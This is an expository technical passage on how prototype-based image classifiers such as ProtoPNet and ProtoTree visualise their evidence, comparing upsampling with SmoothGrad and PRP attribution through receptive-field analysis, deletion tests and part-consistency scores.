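Even when a cell's receptive field covers the whole photograph, some pixels can affect the cell more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the effective receptive field as the region containing every input pixel with a non-negligible impact on a cell. They measure impact by the partial derivative of the cell's value with respect to the pixel, which describes how much the value changes when the pixel changes slightly. They compute this derivative by setting the gradient to 1 at the central cell and 0 at all others, then propagating it back to the input.

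Central pixels have more impact because more paths lead from them to the cell. Take a row of pixels and two layers with filters of width 3. The field is five pixels wide, and the numbers of paths from those pixels are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. With more layers the counts approach a Gaussian, or bell curve. For n layers of stride 1 whose filters have width k and equal weights, its standard deviation is

√(n(k² − 1)/12)

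With filters of width 3, 24 layers give a receptive field of 49 pixels and a standard deviation of 4. With 96 layers, the field grows to 193 pixels, but the standard deviation only doubles to 8. The effective field therefore covers a smaller share of the full field as networks get deeper, which Luo and colleagues found surprising. They suggest that deep layers may keep more information about position than people had assumed.

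The usual picture is partly right, because nearby pixels do tend to matter most. A mean receptive field of 100% is only an upper limit on what a cell depends on. Carmichael and colleagues treat this limit as the typical case when they write that existing prototype networks localise to the full image in most cases. Yet they account for the greater influence of central pixels in their own heat maps, which give extra weight to the centre of each receptive field, and they cite Luo and colleagues as the reason.

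However, these nearby pixels cover a larger area than the box. The bell-curve reasoning gives a rough estimate for VGG16. If all weights are equal and pooling acts like averaging, each layer adds j²(k² − 1)/12 to the curve's variance, where j is the spacing of the layer's inputs in pixels and k is its kernel width. The total is about 764, so the standard deviation is about 28 pixels. Even in this idealised network, only 19% of the impact on the central cell would come from its own 32×32 block, and about 40% from a 50×50 box around it.

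Training tends to widen the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet with a receptive field 505 pixels wide to label the pixels of street scenes. During training, the diameter of its effective field grew from about 100 pixels to almost 150. A circle 150 pixels across contains about 17,700 pixels, seven times as many as ProtoPNet's percentile cut keeps. Wide context may help more in labelling a street scene than in identifying a bird, but the effective field also grew in a ResNet that they trained to classify small images. ProtoPNet's training has no term to discourage this growth, and a cell can come close to a prototype of the right class by using information from anywhere in its field.

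The proof also applies only to networks without non-linear layers, unless one makes further assumptions about how the layers behave. In a real network the derivatives change from image to image, so Luo and colleagues mostly report averages over many inputs. These averages don't show which pixels mattered for one prototype in one photograph. Each derivative also measures the effect of a small change to a single pixel, so it can miss a large combined effect from thousands of distant pixels that each have little impact.

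### The top five per cent

Even if the winning cell is in the right place and depends mainly on nearby pixels, the percentile cut could still pick the wrong pixels, because it also uses the scores of other cells, which don't affect the decision. A pixel can strongly affect the winning cell but lie under a low-scoring neighbour, and the cut then leaves it out.

The cut also doesn't depend on the backbone. If VGG16 and ResNet152 produced the same 49 scores, the software would draw identical boxes, even though a cell depends on at most a 212×212-pixel square in VGG16 and can depend on every pixel in ResNet152. A 50×50-pixel box covers less than 6% of the central VGG16 cell's receptive field. Carmichael and colleagues question whether it is fair to tell a user that only about 5% of the input contributed to part of a decision when the network's structure allows all of it to contribute.

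Drawing the whole receptive field instead would be safe but uninformative, since the box would cover 90% of the photograph for VGG16's central cell and all of it for any cell of ResNet50. The box is useful only if the backbone is built to have small receptive fields, as in Carmichael and colleagues' own network, PixPNet. With an ordinary backbone, the similarity map does not contain enough information to find which pixels within the field matter. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* therefore makes its own pictures by tracing each score back through the network's layers instead of by upsampling.

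## Tracing a similarity score back to pixels

An attribution method uses the backbone's weights, which hold the information missing from the similarity map, to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the winning cell's score. It starts from that score and works backwards through the trained network. This changes the visualisation but not the prototypes, scores or predictions.

Xu-Darme and colleagues trace similarity scores back to pixels in ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They find the cell that best matches a prototype, apply an attribution method, either SmoothGrad or Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), to that cell's similarity score, and keep the top 2% of pixels. In a 224×224 photograph this is about 1,004 pixels, roughly one cell's share of the image, but the pixels can lie anywhere in the cell's receptive field.

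### SmoothGrad

The simplest attribution method uses the gradient. For a similarity score s and a pixel value x_i, the derivative ∂s/∂x_i is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel changes. Multiplying this rate by x_i gives a contribution to the score. In a linear model, s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + …, the derivative is w_i, and w_i·x_i is exactly the pixel's term in the sum.

Deep networks are not linear, and their gradients are erratic. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, added noise to a photograph, too faint for a person to see, and found that the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly. Their solution is to average the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. With the multiplication by the input, the formula is

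attribution_i = x_i · (1/n) · Σ_k ∂s/∂x_i (x + g_k), for k = 1 to n

Here x is the whole image, and each g_k is a new sample of random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues, who were explaining class scores, judged the results by eye. They preferred a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. Xu-Darme and colleagues use 10 copies and 20% noise, then average over the colour channels, take absolute values and blur the result slightly. Taking absolute values means that a pixel that lowered the score ranks as high as one that raised it by the same amount.

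Multiplying by the input also means that a pixel whose value is 0 can never appear in the map. If 0 stands for black, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball, as Smilkov and colleagues point out. Software for ImageNet backbones usually subtracts an average colour first, so pixels of that colour are the ones that can't appear.

After projection, a ProtoPNet prototype matches its own training image exactly, so its similarity is at its maximum and the gradient is zero. The plain gradient would therefore give an empty map for that image. Adding noise smooths the map and also avoids this problem, because the noisy copies no longer match exactly and so have gradients to average. If the noise were tiny, these gradients would still tend to cancel, because opposite disturbances produce opposite gradients, so the noise must be strong enough to change how the network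 responds.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a fixed quantity, called relevance, and passes it back from each layer to the one before until it reaches the pixels. Its central principle is conservation: the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total. The basic rule divides the relevance R_j of a neuron j among the neurons i that feed it:

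R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

The contribution z_ij is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j, and z_j is the sum of all the contributions to j.

Suppose neurons A and B feed a third neuron. A has activation 4 and weight 2, so it contributes 8. B has activation 1 and weight −2, so it contributes −2. The third neuron's output is 6, and so is its relevance. The basic rule gives A 8/6 of that relevance, which is 8, and B −2/6 of it, which is −2, so the total is still 6.

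The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If B contributed −7.9, the sum would be 0.1, and a relevance of 6 would become 480 for A and −474 for B. One common fix adds a small constant to the denominator, at the cost of losing a little relevance. Another, the αβ-rule, separates the positive contributions from the negative ones. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the two parts as relevance, which follows the excitatory effects, and "counter-relevance", which follows the inhibitory ones. The weights α and β set their sizes, with α − β = 1 to preserve the total. For the original contributions of 8 and −2, the three rules give these results:

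| Rule | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 12 | −6 | 6 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

All three rules conserve relevance, but they assign different relevance to B. The last rule leaves B off the map, even though B lowered the output by a quarter. Conservation is therefore not enough to determine a single correct map.

SmoothGrad and LRP are more similar than they appear. In a network whose only non-linearity is the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, LRP's basic rule gives the same map as the gradient multiplied by the input. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite such equivalences as a reason for comparing only two attribution methods. PRP differs from the gradient mainly because it uses α = 1 and β = 0 in the backbone and a special rule for the comparison with the prototype.

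### PRP's rule for the similarity layer

LRP's usual rules divide up a weighted sum, but a prototype's similarity comes from a distance. The numbers that contribute most to the distance are the ones that match worst, so dividing relevance in proportion to them would credit the wrong ones. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *This looks More Like that*, designed PRP to solve this problem. It has four steps:

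1. Set the prototype's relevance equal to its similarity score.
2. Give all of it to the winning cell and none to the other cells.
3. Divide the cell's relevance R among the D numbers in its vector, favouring those closest to the prototype's.
4. Pass these shares back through the backbone with α = 1 and β = 0, and use a separate rule for the pixels themselves.

The third step is the new one. For each number c in the vector, let d_c be the squared difference between the cell and the prototype. Then

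γ_c = 1 / (d_c + ε)

R_c = R · γ_c / (Σ_k γ_k + ε)

with ε = 0.0001. In an invented vector with only two numbers, let the squared differences be 0.01 and 0.04. The squared distance is 0.05, which gives a similarity of 3.04. The two values of γ are 99.0 and 24.9, so the first number receives 2.43 and the second 0.61. When the match is exact, every γ is equal and every number gets the same share. PRP therefore still works on a prototype's own training image, where the plain gradient vanishes.

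The rule for the pixels uses the smallest and largest possible pixel values. Unlike multiplication by the input, it can give relevance to a pixel of value 0.

PRP's rule has a drawback when two vectors match because a feature is absent from both images. The corresponding number is then close to zero in both vectors, so it matches almost perfectly and receives a large share of the relevance. Step 4 sends that share to the inputs that pushed the number up, even though the score was higher because the number stayed low. The supplement to *SIC* (2025), a paper on another similarity-based classifier, makes a related criticism of many attribution methods, including gradient-based ones. It argues that they cannot account for the contribution of a suppressed activation, which networks with ReLUs can treat as the absence of a feature.

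### The yellow square on the stop signs

Gautam and colleagues tested PRP by planting an artefact, an irrelevant mark that a network can use as a shortcut. They used photographs of American traffic signs from the LISA dataset, grouped the 47 types of sign into five classes and put a yellow square, like a sticky note, on stop signs. They trained a ProtoPNet with a ResNet34 backbone and ten prototypes per class on each version of the data. Then they tested it on stop signs with and without the square.

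If the displayed regions were accurate, deleting the prototypes that highlight the square would fix the problem. Gautam and colleagues deleted the prototypes whose ProtoPNet heat maps highlighted the square, then retrained the last layer, which sets the prototypes' weights. They did this with three versions of the training data. The square was on all the stop signs in the first version and on half of them in the second. The third was a backdoor attack, in which 15% of the stop signs carried the square and the label "speed limit". The table gives the share of stop signs that each network classified correctly.

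| Training data | Test signs | Full network | Suspects removed | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on all stop signs | With square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| | Without | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Square on half | With square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Without | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Backdoor | With square | 1.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| | Without | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

The first network relied almost entirely on the square, recognising only 6.5% of stop signs without the square. None of its ten stop-sign heat maps clearly highlighted the square, though those for prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to cover part of it. Removing both prototypes cut accuracy on signs with the square by 78 percentage points. Retraining the last layer restored most of that accuracy but did not improve accuracy on signs without the square. The remaining eight prototypes must therefore also have carried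 information about the square, although their heat maps did not clearly show it.

Gautam and colleagues made heat maps and PRP maps of the same test photograph, using the network trained with the square on half the signs. The heat maps covered wide areas and were often centred near the square. The PRP maps picked out the square for all ten prototypes, strongly for seven and weakly for three. For prototype 5, the relevance fell on both the square and the letters "ST". Deleting the two prototypes that looked suspicious in the heat maps did not change accuracy on signs with the square. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network could recognise 94.6% of stop signs without the square and so had little accuracy to lose.

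The backdoor experiment is more convincing, because the PRP maps agree with the behaviour of the same network. In the heat maps, only prototype 4 of the speed-limit class appeared to have learned the square, but in the PRP maps almost all ten prototypes responded to it. With prototype 4 removed, the network still misclassified 93.5% of the stop signs marked with the square, as one would expect if the PRP maps were right.

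PRP gave a similar result for a naturally occurring artefact. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, about 15–20% of the horse images carry a photographer's watermark. The heat map of one horse prototype covered the lower left corner, which contained both grass and text, while PRP put the relevance on parts of the text. Here Gautam and colleagues had no versions of the photographs without the watermark to test, so the PRP map is the only evidence that the prototype responds to it.

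They also compared the two displays by rebuilding images. Starting from a random image, they copied in the pixels of a real stop sign, most relevant first, and recorded how quickly the prototype's similarity rose. On average over 50 signs and all the stop-sign prototypes, the similarity rose more steeply when the pixels were ordered by PRP than by the heat maps, both with the square and without it. However, the heat maps included every cell while PRP used only the winning one, so some of PRP's advantage may come from ignoring the other cells, which ProtoTree's display also does without any attribution. Xu-Darme and colleagues later compared the methods by deleting pixels and found both PRP and SmoothGrad more faithful than upsampling, though PRP does badly in at least one other test.

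The rebuilding test also revealed a limit of PRP. Prototypes 6 and 8 of the half-marked network scored highly even on random noise, so they had learned nothing specific. Their PRP maps still showed some relevance on the square. Because of conservation, PRP has to distribute the whole score over the pixels, even when the score barely depends on the photograph.

Since nearly every prototype had learned the square, Gautam and colleagues proposed removing the marked images from the training data. They clustered the images into two groups, treating the ten PRP maps of each image as ten views of it. They tested two clustering methods. Co-Reg separated marked from clean images with 99.6% accuracy when half were marked, 94.5% when a fifth were, and 99.4% in the backdoor case. CoMVC was almost perfect in the first case but much less accurate in the other two. An earlier method that clusters a single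 LRP map per image reached 54.1%, 75.9% and 83.2%. Calling every image clean would score about 80% in the second case, so the earlier method had found almost nothing there. A person still has to look at the groups to decide which one contains an artefact.

PRP took 0.71 seconds per map on the test hardware, compared with 0.001 seconds for upsampling. At that speed, locating one class's ten prototypes in a new photograph would take about seven seconds. Making pictures of all 2,000 prototypes in a bird classifier would take about 24 minutes, but the software only has to do this once. Xu-Darme and colleagues found PRP about 1.4 times slower than SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies of the image.

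### Attribution methods in CaBRNet

CaBRNet, the open-source library by Xu-Darme and colleagues, lets users switch between these displays. Its 2024 paper lists five attribution methods:

- upsampling of the similarity map
- SmoothGrad
- backpropagation, the plain gradient without averaging
- PRP
- RandGrads, which returns random values as a baseline for comparisons

In CaBRNet, one line in a configuration file selects the method, and another selects the form of the picture, such as a box, a crop or a heat map. The library also loads ProtoPNet and ProtoTree models trained with the original code, so users can redraw old explanations without retraining. CEA-LIST, the French institute that maintains CaBRNet, has since added support for ProtoPool, another prototype network.

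Because attribution is separate from display, a new attribution method only has to compute a value for each pixel from a network, an image and a winning cell. For methods that need only gradients, much of the code already exists. According to Frama-C's *Refactor gradient-based attribution methods to use Captum implementation*, a note on a change to CaBRNet's code, the developers moved these methods to Captum, a general attribution library, and added one called "saliency". A method like PRP takes more work because it needs a propagation rule for every type of layer in the backbone, and a new backbone may contain new types.

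### An outside explainer for a self-explaining model

Using attribution is in tension with the reason for building prototype networks. In the CaBRNet paper, Xu-Darme and colleagues describe that reason as a preference for a simple decision process over a post hoc approximation of a complex one. *This looks more like that*, a 2021 preprint by Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, likewise describes self-explaining networks as working "without a further need of post-hoc explanation methods", but then introduces PRP, which adapts a post hoc method to explain one of them.

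The objection has merit, because an attribution map depends on choices that the classifier does not determine. Someone has to choose the noise level and number of noisy copies for SmoothGrad, or the rules for LRP. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) says the main issue with LRP's variants is the need to adjust such settings or mix rules for each dataset. Some of these choices have been based on appearance. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends α = 2 and β = 1 for "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps".

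The maps also have known errors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that under some LRP rules an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. SmoothGrad's noise can push pixels outside the range of valid values, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that this accounts for up to 12.6% noise in SmoothGrad's maps. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth to check their maps against.

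Replacing upsampling with PRP or SmoothGrad does not make ProtoPNet any less self-explaining, because the model already relied on an outside method to explain its scores. Upsampling is also applied to a finished network to estimate which pixels a score came from. It uses less information than PRP or SmoothGrad, since it takes only the 49 similarity scores and ignores the backbone's weights and receptive fields. Gautam and colleagues call it "model-agnostic" for this reason.

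This reply is right about upsampling, but it defends attribution only as the better of the two methods. It also concedes that the pictures in "this looks like that" were never part of the model's reasoning. Xu-Darme and colleagues, who recommend the more faithful maps, go further, concluding that prototype networks with deep convolutional backbones "are not actually explainable-by-design". They stress that a saliency map, their term for an attribution map, is only material for building an explanation. Even a perfect map would show which part of the image produced the similarity score, but not which features of that part matched the prototype.

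Another approach is to build a network whose own computation produces the pixel-level explanation. *SIC* compares images with stored examples from the training set. Its layers, called B-cos transformations, align their weights with their inputs so that the contributions of pixels form a coherent picture. This removes the need for a separate explainer but requires training a different classifier, whereas PRP and SmoothGrad work on existing networks.

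## False highlighting of the background and of the wrong body part

Xu-Darme and colleagues show an explanation from a ProtoTree trained on bird photographs in which the crops from the new photograph and the training photograph both seem to centre on tree branches. A user could reasonably conclude that the network recognises the species by its perch and will fail on the same bird in a different setting. But the crops might be in the wrong place, in which case the fix is better software for drawing them, rather than the retraining that a network relying on branches would need.

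Xu-Darme and colleagues ran two experiments to tell these cases apart. The first measures faithfulness by blacking out pixels and recording how the similarity score changes. The second uses the segmentations in CUB to measure object overlap.

### Blacking out the most important pixels

The deletion test checks whether the pixels that a visualisation ranks highest really affect the score:

1. Find the winning cell for a prototype and record its similarity score, s.
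2. Rank the photograph's pixels by importance, according to upsampling, PRP or SmoothGrad.
3. Black out the top a% and run the altered photograph through the network.
4. Read the new score s′ at the same cell and compute the ratio s′/s.

A ratio near 1 means the blacked-out pixels hardly affected the score, and a ratio near 0 means they accounted for almost all of it. The shorter version of the paper prints the inverse of this ratio, but its results follow the definition given here. Reading the score at the same cell matters because a different cell could otherwise become the best match and hide the drop in score.

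Xu-Darme and colleagues averaged the ratio over deletions from 0% to 2% of the photograph, in steps of 0.1%. They stopped at 2%, or about 1,004 pixels, because a network can behave unpredictably on images unlike its training data, such as photographs with large black areas. As a baseline, they also blacked out pixels in random order.

In one example, blacking out the pixels that upsampling ranked highest had little or no effect on the score. Blacking out the 1% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest cut the score to 2% of its original value, and PRP's ranking produced the same drop with only 0.5% of pixels blacked out.

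The table gives the average ratios for all the networks tested. Lower ratios are better. In each cell, the left value is for prototypes in their own training photographs, and the right value is for matching patches in test photographs.

| Network and photographs | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrad | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19, cropped birds | 0.41 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.70 | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.94 |
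| ProtoPNet, ResNet50, cropped birds | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50, cars | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50, birds | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50, cars | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.97 |

Upsampling did worse than both attribution methods in every row. For ProtoTree on birds, it was barely better than choosing pixels at random.

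Stray peaks cannot explain ProtoTree's result, because its software keeps only the winning cell before it enlarges the map. The top 2% of pixels therefore form a spot about the size of one cell, where the software places the winning cell. Blacking out that spot left the score almost unchanged. This may be partly because the cell depends on a large area, so any spot of 1,004 pixels contains only a small share of what matters. But the same number of pixels that PRP selected elsewhere mattered much more.

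The pattern of the blacked-out pixels might also favour the attribution methods. Scattered black dots create many artificial edges, which could disturb the network's filters more than one compact black spot. The random baseline suggests that this effect is small for ProtoTree, since random dots left 98% to 99% of the score on the bird photographs. However, most random dots fall far from the winning cell, so random dots near that cell would have been a fairer comparison.

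PRP also does not beat upsampling in every network. Carmichael and colleagues ran the test in reverse, starting from a random image and restoring a photograph's pixels in order of importance. They measured the area under the curve of the similarity score as it recovered, so higher is better. PRP scored 0.95 and upsampling 0.88 with a ResNet18 cut off after its second stage, but PRP scored 0.34 and upsampling 0.42 with a ResNet50 cut off after its third. Xu-Darme and colleagues used the whole of ResNet50, so the results do not contradict each other, but it is worth testing PRP on a particular network before relying on it there.

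### How the similarity formula affects the ratio

The ratios in a single row of the table are comparable, but those for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are not, because the two networks convert distance into similarity differently. Suppose that blacking out some pixels moves a cell's vector 0.1 further from the prototype. The formulas that Xu-Darme and colleagues give, with ProtoPNet's ε set to 0.0001, lead to these ratios:

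| Distance before deletion | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact match) | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

A slight disturbance to an exact match halves the score in ProtoPNet, whose logarithm peaks sharply there, but lowers it by 1% in ProtoTree, whose exponential is flat there. Since projection gives every prototype an exact match in its own training photograph, this difference would explain why prototypes lose more of their score than test patches in ProtoPNet, but less in ProtoTree with the two attribution methods. It also fits a result in the supplement by Xu-Darme and colleagues, where the scores of nearly all ProtoTree prototypes stayed close to their original values when they blacked out 1% of the photograph or less.

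The test patches are therefore better evidence than the prototypes, and they confirm the main result. On birds, removing the pixels highlighted by upsampling left an average of 95% of a ProtoTree score, while removing those highlighted by PRP left 65%.

They also help to explain why upsampling did so much better for ProtoPNet on birds. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that the reason is cropping, because they cropped the bird photographs for ProtoPNet but not for ProtoTree. When the bird fills the photograph, even a badly placed region is likely to include pixels that matter. For test patches with ResNet50, upsampling's improvement over random pixels is 69% of PRP's improvement for ProtoPNet on cropped birds, and 9% for ProtoTree on uncropped ones. On cars, where the two models differed in design but not in cropping, it is 23% for both. ProtoPNet's good result on birds is therefore probably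 due more to the cropped photographs than to its way of drawing regions.

Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the deletions to 10% of the photograph, ranking pixels with PRP, and recorded when the prototypes' average score fell below a fifth of its original value. This took less than 2% of the pixels for ProtoPNet with ResNet50, but about 7% for ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet with VGG19. They infer that ProtoTree's prototypes have larger effective receptive fields, perhaps because all classes share them and they cannot specialise in very small details. This inference is doubtful because the two networks use different formulas to convert distance into a score. Starting from an exact match, a ProtoPNet score falls to a fifth when the squared distance reaches 0.19, but a ProtoTree score does so only at 1.61, so ProtoTree would need more deletion even if both networks used the same pixels.

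The formula cannot explain the difference between ProtoPNet's two backbones. VGG19 seems to spread a prototype's evidence over a larger area than ResNet50 does, even though ResNet50 has the larger theoretical receptive field.

### How a background cell can describe the bird

A cell over a branch can be the closest match to a head prototype because its vector also contains information from the surrounding pixels. Suppose the bird's head is in row 3, column 3 of the 7×7 grid, and column 5 of the same row contains only a branch. The centres of these cells are 64 pixels apart. The trained ResNet that Luo and colleagues measured had an effective receptive field almost 150 pixels across. A field of that size centred on the branch cell would extend about 75 pixels in each direction, far enough to reach the head.

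Training does not discourage matching a head prototype to a cell over the branch, because any cell in the photograph may supply the match. The branch cell might contain clearer information about the head than the cell directly over it. For example, the cell over the head also takes in the breast and wing, while the branch cell might combine the head with a plain background. If the branch cell's vector is the closest to the prototype, projection stores that vector, and the software shows the prototype as a picture of a branch.

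In a new photograph with a similar layout, the network's best match may again lie beside the bird. The user sees two branches side by side, although the network has compared two heads. Blacking out the branch would barely change the score, but blacking out the head would lower it sharply. ProtoTree's deletion test results follow this pattern, but they are averages, so they do not show how often it occurs.

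### Overlap with the bird

In the second experiment, Xu-Darme and colleagues again took the 2% of pixels that each method ranked highest. They counted a prototype or test patch as irrelevant if less than 5% of those pixels fell on the bird. The table gives the percentage of irrelevant prototypes on the left and irrelevant test patches on the right.

| Network | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
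| ProtoPNet, VGG19, cropped birds | 15.4 / 23.3 | 10.0 / 16.6 | 11.3 / 19.9 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50, cropped birds | 2.1 / 8.8 | 1.4 / 8.0 | 0.9 / 6.1 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50, uncropped birds | 35.4 / 51.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 8.7 / 14.5 |

More than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes and half of its test patches appear to show background when visualised with upsampling, but only one prototype does with PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that upsampling creates a false sense of bias, which more faithful visualisations largely remove.

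The low percentages for PRP are weaker evidence than they look, because the 5% threshold is easy to pass. Only about 50 of the 1,004 pixels need to touch the bird. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each CUB training photograph the bird covers. The species averages range from 5.4% for the scissor-tailed flycatcher to 21.8% for the whip-poor-will, with a mean of about 12% across the 200 species. If 1,004 pixels were placed at random on a photograph with average coverage, about 120 would fall on the bird. A random map would therefore usually count as relevant. Xu-Darme and colleagues included random maps in the deletion test but not in this one, so their table does not show how random maps would score.

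The threshold also favours scattered pixels over compact regions, because pixels spread across the photograph will almost certainly touch the bird somewhere, while a compact spot beside it may not. This difference in shape may explain some of the drop from 35.4% to 0.5%.

Even a faithful map could pass the test with most of its pixels on branches, because a prototype would count as relevant if 94% of PRP's pixels were on the background and 6% on the bird. The caption to the branch example is worded more cautiously than the general conclusion. It describes the network as "actually also taking the bird into account", which leaves open how much the network uses the branches.

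Object overlap cannot show that a map is faithful to the network, whatever the threshold. A program that outlined the bird in every photograph and ignored the network would have perfect overlap, but its outlines would contain no information about the network's decisions. A faithful map of a biased network should have low overlap. For example, PRP correctly highlighted the yellow square on the stop signs, even though the square was irrelevant to the task.

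The case for false highlighting therefore rests on the deletion test. That case is good for ProtoTree, because the score hardly depends on the pixels that upsampling highlights, so a crop showing a branch is poor evidence that the network uses the branch. ProtoTree may still use the background, though. Blacking out PRP's top pixels left most of the score intact on average, and the score that remained could come from the bird, the branches or both. Finding out would require changing the whole background while leaving the bird unchanged.

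Failing the overlap test is more informative than passing it. In ProtoPNet with VGG19, PRP still places 10.0% of the prototypes and 16.6% of the test patches off the bird, and the figures for SmoothGrad are slightly higher. These photographs were cropped, so the bird filled more of the frame and random pixels would have passed even more easily. Both attribution methods also did much better than random pixels in this network's deletion test. The most likely explanation is that some of the network's prototypes really respond to the background. With 2,000 prototypes, 10.0% would be about 200 of them.

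This does not necessarily make VGG19 a worse backbone than ResNet50, because VGG19 was pretrained on ImageNet's general photographs and ResNet50 on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals. A network already trained to distinguish species may have relied less on the background. Xu-Darme and colleagues acknowledge that either the architecture or the pretraining could be the cause.

### Landing on the same body part

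Object overlap also does not detect errors within the bird. A highlighted region on the tail overlaps the bird perfectly even if the score depends on the head. Researchers study such errors using the body parts that CUB's annotators marked.

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) introduced two scores based on these marks. Both start by enlarging a prototype's similarity map and centring a box of 72×72 pixels on its highest point. The parts inside the box count as detected by the prototype.

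The consistency score measures whether a prototype keeps finding the same part. For each part i, let

a_i = (test photographs with part i inside the box) / (all test photographs of the prototype's class)

A prototype is consistent if its highest a_i is at least 0.8, and the score is the percentage of consistent prototypes. Suppose a species has 30 test photographs. If the box contains the crown in 25 of them, a_i for the crown is 0.83 and the prototype is consistent. If it contains the crown in only 23, and no other part more often, the highest a_i is 0.77 and the prototype is not consistent.

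The stability score measures whether a prototype finds the same parts after a small disturbance. Huang and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each test photograph and place the box again. The score is the percentage of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts as it did before the noise, averaged over the prototypes. They report similar results for adversarial noise, which an algorithm designs to disrupt the similarity map.

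They tested each network with five backbones. The table gives the lowest and highest result in per cent.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
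| Huang and colleagues' network | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

With every backbone, at least two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed the consistency test. One inconsistent prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo highlighted the wing, belly or feet in different photographs, while a consistent one for the same species highlighted the head in nearly every photograph. Huang and colleagues conclude that a few well-chosen pictures are not enough to show that a network is interpretable. ProtoTree's low scores are harder to interpret, because consistency is defined for prototypes that each belong to one class, and ProtoTree's classes share prototypes.

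More accurate networks generally had higher scores. Within ProtoPNet, species with a larger share of consistent prototypes were also easier to classify, and consistency rose during training. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict. However, the photographs could be a common cause, since a species that nearly always appears in the same pose is probably easier both to recognise and to match in the same place.

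Results from Huang and colleagues' own network show that consistency can rise for reasons that have little to do with location. With ResNet34, ProtoPNet's consistency was 15.1%. Changing the similarity measure, training settings and loss raised it to 52.9%, and computing each class score only from that class's own prototypes raised it further to 67.5%. Huang and colleagues argue that the original last layer penalises a wing prototype for matching the almost identical wing of another species, which pushes the prototype away from the wing.

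The last change Huang and colleagues made was aimed at location. They added a loss that makes the similarities between pairs of cells in the deep grid resemble those in a shallow layer, because shallow layers have small receptive fields and preserve the layout of the photograph better than deep ones. For ResNet34, agreement between the two layers rose from 12.4% to 70.8% on their measure, but consistency rose by only 3.1 points, to 70.6%. A much closer match between the grid and the photograph therefore made little difference to consistency, at least on top of the other changes.

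### The 72×72-pixel box

Carmichael and colleagues call the box's fixed size across architectures a notable weakness. The box covers 5,184 pixels, about 10% of a 224×224 photograph. This is twice as many pixels as ProtoPNet's percentile cut keeps and five times the area of one cell, so the test does not measure the region that a user sees.

The box can also be larger than the area that affects the cell. Carmichael and colleagues tested a VGG11 cut off after its fourth pooling layer, in which a cell can depend on an average of 8.31% of the photograph, or about 4,170 pixels. A body part near the edge of the box may count as found even though it cannot affect the cell. In ResNet152 the box is instead too small, because the cell can depend on pixels anywhere in the photograph and nearly all of them lie outside the box.

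A box this large makes consistency easier to achieve, particularly in uncropped photographs, where the average bird covers about 6,000 pixels, only slightly more than the box. A prototype that responded to the middle of any bird, without distinguishing parts, could have the breast or belly in its box most of the time and be counted as consistent.

In other cases the score is too strict. Its denominator includes photographs in which the part is hidden, so a prototype that found a leg every time it was visible would fail if the leg was hidden in 30% of the photographs. Carmichael and colleagues correct this by counting only photographs that show the part. They keep the fixed box so that their results can be compared with earlier ones.

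The position of the box is a more serious problem. It comes from the enlarged similarity map, so the score depends on the assumption that a cell's place in the grid shows where its information came from. Carmichael and colleagues found that replacing only the mapping from grid cells to image locations could change a network's consistency by more than 20 points.

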